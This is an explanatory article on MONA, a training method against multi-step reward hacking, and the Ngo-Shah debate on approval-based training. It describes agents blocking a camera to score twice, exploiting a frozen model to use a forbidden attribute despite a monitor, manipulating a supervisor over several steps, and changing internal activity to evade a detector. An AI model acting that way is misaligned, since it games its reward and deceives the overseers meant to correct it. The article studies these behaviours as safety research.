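In a second task, an agent moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and should push one of them into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and −0.01 for every other move, so it can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box.

The overseer in this task is a calculation. Farquhar and colleagues defined an ideal reward, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, and found the best policy for it. They then computed the total reward this policy could expect from each state, added random noise, and used the result as the approval. The approval is therefore based on the assumption that a well-behaved agent will make all the later choices.

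This assumption keeps the agent from blocking the camera. Suppose the agent can push a box into the hole in five moves, or block the camera and score twice in fifteen moves. Walking towards the camera takes the agent one move away from the honest route.

| First move | Total if the later choices are well-behaved | Total if the agent goes on to block the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the box it should push | 0.96 | 1.85 |
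| Towards blocking the camera | 0.94 | 1.87 |

For an agent that has learned to block the camera, the right-hand column is the more accurate forecast, but training on it would reinforce the blocking. Training on the left-hand column would teach the agent to do the task properly, even though that forecast is wrong for this agent. In this case, a rater shouldn't assume the agent will do what it usually does next, because that is the behaviour the developer wants to get rid of.

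MONA protects only by changing the agent's early moves. It keeps the immediate reward, so an agent that found the camera already blocked and the second box beside the hole would still push the box in for 1 point, even though the approval is based on the agent leaving that box alone. But the agent never gains by walking to the camera, so it will seldom get into that position.

The two moves in the left-hand column differ by only 0.02, so the approval must be accurate to guide a one-step agent. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each state's value, the better move still scores higher about 92% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the noisiest setting for which the paper shows the full spread of behaviour, the better move scores higher barely more than half the time.

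Farquhar and colleagues therefore tried longer horizons, in which an agent optimises over several steps instead of one. With exact foresight, the one-step agent did the task as intended, and agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier foresight, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, agents performed well without hacking at some horizon. However, very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval.

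The researchers trained neural networks on the same task, and the agent learned to hack in two of three ordinary runs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the researchers' released data. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent hacked 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. In a later test, the researchers started from a policy that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior.

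### Whose later choices the overseer imagines

People can't compute an ideal policy for most tasks, so their approval has to rest on some other idea of who will continue. Farquhar and colleagues describe six possibilities, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Who makes the later choices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The overseer, in imagination | Rejects steps that only the agent could build on |
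| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The agent, in imagination | Gives no credit for steps whose use the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Either of the above | The forecaster may expect a hack to pay off and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The overseer, in simulation | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
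| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent, in simulation | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the real task | The agent, in reality | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Safety depends less on who continues after the agent's action than on whether anyone carries out the later steps. The overseer continues in both the first and fourth rows, and the agent in both the second and fifth, yet the two rows in each pair differ in safety. An imagined continuation can only contain steps the overseer can think of, so the agent earns approval only for plans that make sense to the overseer. When the later steps are carried out, in simulation or in reality, the agent is also rewarded for plans that nobody has understood.

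Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they class the ratings in the coding task under it. But those ratings are hardly a forecast, because the rating model checked whether each test was valid and correct, and its instructions didn't mention who would write the program. A correct but easy test does no harm if the programmer tries to solve the whole problem, but it does a lot of harm if the programmer tries only to pass the tests.

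The overseer can still see some of what follows an action. Replying to comments on the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues recommend showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many simple mistakes. If the agent clicks on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, the overseer sees the menu open and can approve of going back. An occasional wrong approval then does little harm, as long as the overseer doesn't repeat it at the next step.

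### When a frozen model finishes the task

Rollouts seem to provide foresight without anyone having to forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tested them as a source of approval in an artificial loan task, where an agent summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The agent is not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right decision and -1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

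MONA agents trained with a language model's ratings as the approval came close to this limit, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect their results. Ordinary agents scored higher because nationality influenced their decisions, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. The researchers then replaced the ratings with rollouts, in which a frozen model made the decision after each summary. The agents soon learned to exploit the frozen model, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

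A frozen model can't cooperate with the agent the way the agent's own later self could. But in the causal diagram, the approval now depends on events that follow the action. The agent can influence those events, so it has an incentive to do so.

Math-Shepherd labels the steps of a solution in the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out using such labels as a source of approval. This seldom matters in mathematics, where the agent can't change the known answer, but it matters a great deal when the agent can affect how its work is measured. Suppose an honest programmer of average skill finishes the coding task from each set of tests and passes 60% of the thorough tests and 95% of the easy ones. The easy tests then get the higher rollout score. A well-behaved continuation avoided this problem in the gridworld because it never takes advantage of a blocked camera, but an honest programmer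 benefits from easy tests even without cheating.

More rollouts wouldn't correct this. A process reward model trained on such scores would learn to favour steps that make success easier to claim, and scoring steps by their advantage under a separate prover policy would favour the same steps. Developers can avoid the problem by scoring the rollouts with something the agent can't influence, such as hidden tests. Where no such measure exists, they can ask an overseer to rate a sample of steps from the prefix alone, then examine any step with a high rollout score whose use the overseer can't explain.

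### Ngo's objection and Shah's reply

Training on approval goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. In 2020, Richard Ngo criticised it in *Arguments against myopic training*, an essay that Farquhar and colleagues credit for some of their own doubts. Ngo's main objection is that the method moves the planning from the agent to the supervisor. In ordinary training, a supervisor only has to recognise a good result, and the agent learns which actions lead to it, whereas a supervisor who gives approval must predict every mechanism the agent should learn to use. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could learn from wins and losses. Ngo thinks it would have taken years or decades longer to develop if people had first needed to understand the merits of each of its moves.

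Ngo's example is an agent that sends an email. In ordinary training, the supervisor can give the email a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. If a good reply is worth 1 and arrives 60% of the time, the agent learns that sending the email is worth 0.6. When training on approval, the supervisor has to estimate the 0.6 before anyone has replied.

If the agent is assumed to handle any answer as well as possible, 0.6 is the optimal action value, Q\*, the best single-step feedback a supervisor can give. However, the agent then has to learn to predict Q\*, which can require as much long-term reasoning as ordinary training does. Ngo concludes that short-sighted training need not produce an agent that thinks short-sightedly. Rohin Shah, later an author of MONA, agrees but defends the training on other grounds.

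Ngo also points out that any approval function *M* is the optimal action value for some ordinary reward:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

In the email example, let γ be 1, and let the best next action have an approval of 1 after a good answer and 0 after a bad one. The converted reward for sending the email is then 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 if the answer is good and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 if it is bad. Adding the later 1 or 0 brings the total to 0.6 in both cases, so the agent gets no extra reward for a good answer, as with MONA's approval. Shah accepts that the converted reward would be as safe as the approval, but sees no reason for the conversion. Someone must produce the approvals first, and these already show which action deserves credit, which the agent has to work out again after the conversion.

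Shah's main argument is that a small error in a reward function can make a disastrous plan score highest, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to do so, because people would have to approve the plan step by step. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to drive in circles instead of finishing the race. Shah argues that a person rating its actions wouldn't have approved of the circling. He also notes that someone has to predict long-term effects in any case, since nobody can wait a hundred years to rate an action, and he would rather people do it than an agent whose judgement they can't yet trust.

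Ngo doubts that approval can be both useful and safe. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to work propaganda into it. To rate the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. A prediction detailed enough to show whether the book will sell may also contain the propaganda, which may persuade the supervisor. A vaguer prediction would protect the supervisor but might be too vague to train a capable agent.

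Shah proposed a middle course, which Ngo calls semi-myopia. The supervisor waits until the run is over and then rates each action separately. The email agent's supervisor, for example, could read the answer before rating the actions. Ngo agrees that this makes the supervisor's job easier but says it allows more manipulation. If ten actions together deceive the supervisor about the state they lead to, the supervisor will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce the deception as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Shah replies that a supervisor who fears a ten-step manipulation shouldn't wait ten steps before rating the actions. Liu and colleagues took this middle course with the AI judge they showed the whole run, as did RLHS, in which customers rate a chatbot after learning what they bought.

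By the end of the exchange, both agreed that they differ on whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Shah thinks they can if the overseer is more capable than the agent, for example because other AI systems help with the rating. He concedes that if the agent is more capable, the overseer would probably have to judge its actions by their estimated consequences.

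MONA's experiments partly support both Shah and Ngo. The coding agents improved with ratings that involved almost no prediction, which favours Shah, but the task had only two steps and the agents still earned an outcome reward for the second. In the gridworld, the researchers had to solve the whole task before they could compute the approval, so they did the planning that Ngo says falls to the supervisor. The loan task confirms the risk Ngo sees in waiting for consequences, even when a frozen model produces them.

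### What the method costs

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA agents will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinarily trained ones, because MONA doesn't train them to maximise the total. They also won't learn excellent plans that their overseer can't follow. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on those players' approval would probably have learned not to play it. MONA agents can still outdo their overseers, since judging a step is often easier than thinking of it, and an agent can work faster and on a larger scale than people.

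The overseer also has to choose the size of a step, which might be one click or a hundred. MONA gives no protection against anything the agent can do within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and no single step can do unacceptable damage. With smaller steps, the overseer has to give more ratings, and each rating requires a forecast over more remaining steps.

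In early 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because there was little serious reward hacking and developers could still detect and correct it. They recommended monitoring instead, but warned that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to hide its behaviour. The cases in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* weaken the advice against using MONA, although they don't show how many of the hacks needed several coordinated steps. That paper compares ways of using monitors during training. It also supports the warning by citing evidence that when a detector that reads a model's internal activity supplies most of the reward, the model changes that activity to evade the detector.

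The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) names MONA as one remedy for deception by agents and notes that rewarding only the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. For long tasks, *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses hindsight to refine the value of each step when the only reward comes at the end. This suits tasks with a trustworthy final check, but by the reasoning behind MONA, it would also credit the early steps of a hack.

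The original team has moved on to other projects. Heath's study is a first attempt to replace the computed approval with a learned one. Heath trained two simple classifiers on steps from sample runs, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task as intended has little opportunity to hack, so we can't tell from this result whether learned approval is safe. The classifiers also need examples of hacking, and an overseer can't supply examples of hacks that nobody has noticed.
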